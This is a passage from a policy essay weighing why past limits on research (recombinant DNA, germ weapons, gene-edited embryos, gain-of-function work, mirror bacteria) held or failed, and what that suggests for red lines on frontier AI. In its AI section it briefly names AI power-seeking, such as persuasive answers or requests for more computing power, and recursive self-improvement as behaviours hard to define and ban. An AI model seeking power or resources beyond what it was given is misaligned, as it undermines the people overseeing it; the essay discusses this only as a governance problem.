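| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Scientists and some funders | Yes | No | None yet | Mostly | Untested |

Low commercial value explains less about why people accept limits on research than many tend to think. The Soviet Union built germ weapons even though they had no market, because its government wanted them for other reasons. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research despite its great commercial value, but only for months, and the rules that followed loosened within a few years. Commercial value may affect how long a limit lasts more than whether people accept it.

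Making a violation public helps only if somebody acts on it. Syria's chemical attacks continued after people around the world had seen the victims. He Jiankui's experiment was just as public, but a court could imprison him, and no court could do that to the Syrian government. States enforced the limits on individual scientists, while the treaties had to restrain states themselves.

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research was helped by the small number of laboratories involved, because eleven well-connected people could reach nearly everyone able to do the work. By contrast, once gene editing became cheap, hundreds of fertility clinics could probably have tried what He Jiankui did. But having few participants doesn't guarantee compliance, since one determined government was enough to break the Biological Weapons Convention.

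Agreement among scientists seems to matter most when it includes the people who would otherwise do the forbidden work. Berg and some of the mirror-life signatories, for example, gave up projects of their own. Agreement is the most popular explanation for why earlier limits held, but He Jiankui's case is the clearest evidence against relying on it, because he went ahead with work that nearly all of his colleagues condemned. The pause in funding for gain-of-function research held even though scientists were deeply split, because the government controlled the money.

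These cases are limited evidence. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in 16 ways, and there are only seven cases, one of them untested. The cases also influenced one another, so they are not independent.

Selection bias is a worse problem, because writers choose famous limits, and limits become famous by succeeding neatly or failing dramatically. Research that scientists quietly decided against and violations that nobody discovered leave few records. If the Soviet Union had prevented the anthrax leak and the defections, historians might now cite the germ-weapons treaty as proof that a ban can work without inspections.

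### Where AI differs

Cuéllar and colleagues give two reasons for optimism about mirror bacteria: the bacteria do not exist yet, and their benefits would be small. Neither reason applies to frontier AI. Companies already sell models with some of the traits that S.5493 would ban, and customers pay for them because they are useful. Sana Zakaria, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Ireland that there was still time to prepare for mirror life, but that with AI "we're now playing catch-up". A ban on full recursive self-improvement might be closer to the mirror-life case if that process has not begun, though companies have a strong reason to want it.

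*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* cites competition for leadership as a reason for developers to put speed ahead of safety. Biologists also compete, but mostly for credit, and the scientists who stopped work in 1974 had no investors expecting a return on billions of dollars.

Terms are also harder to define for AI. An embryologist can count days, and a chemist can weigh a nerve agent. The essay uses the example of "power-seeking", where a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power might or might not be harmless. It suggests first marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using individual cases to shrink the grey area between them. Courts do something similar over decades. The argument over mirror ribosomes has lasted two years without narrowing the gap much, and AI models will probably change too quickly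 for this method.

Proof is also harder, partly because, as the essay points out, engineers usually cannot trace why a language model gives a particular answer. Biologists in the 1970s could test weakened bacteria in the gut, but some dangerous AI behaviour may appear only in systems that nobody has built yet.

Limits on training frontier models may be easier to enforce because only a few companies can train one, perhaps fewer than the laboratories that could do Berg's recombinant DNA experiments. But small experiments on training methods are more like gene editing in 2018, which needed little equipment.

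Countries may also draw their lines in different places for historical, religious or cultural reasons. GESDA's *Defining the Red Line in Research* concludes that rules for modern science must be worldwide or they will not work. The 14-day limit on embryo research is a counterexample, since it spread without a treaty and lasted for decades even though some countries never made it law. But a country that allowed longer experiments would not have threatened anyone else's security. Governments fear that a rival who ignores limits on AI will gain power over those who keep them, so the history of germ weapons is a much closer comparison for AI than the history of embryo research.
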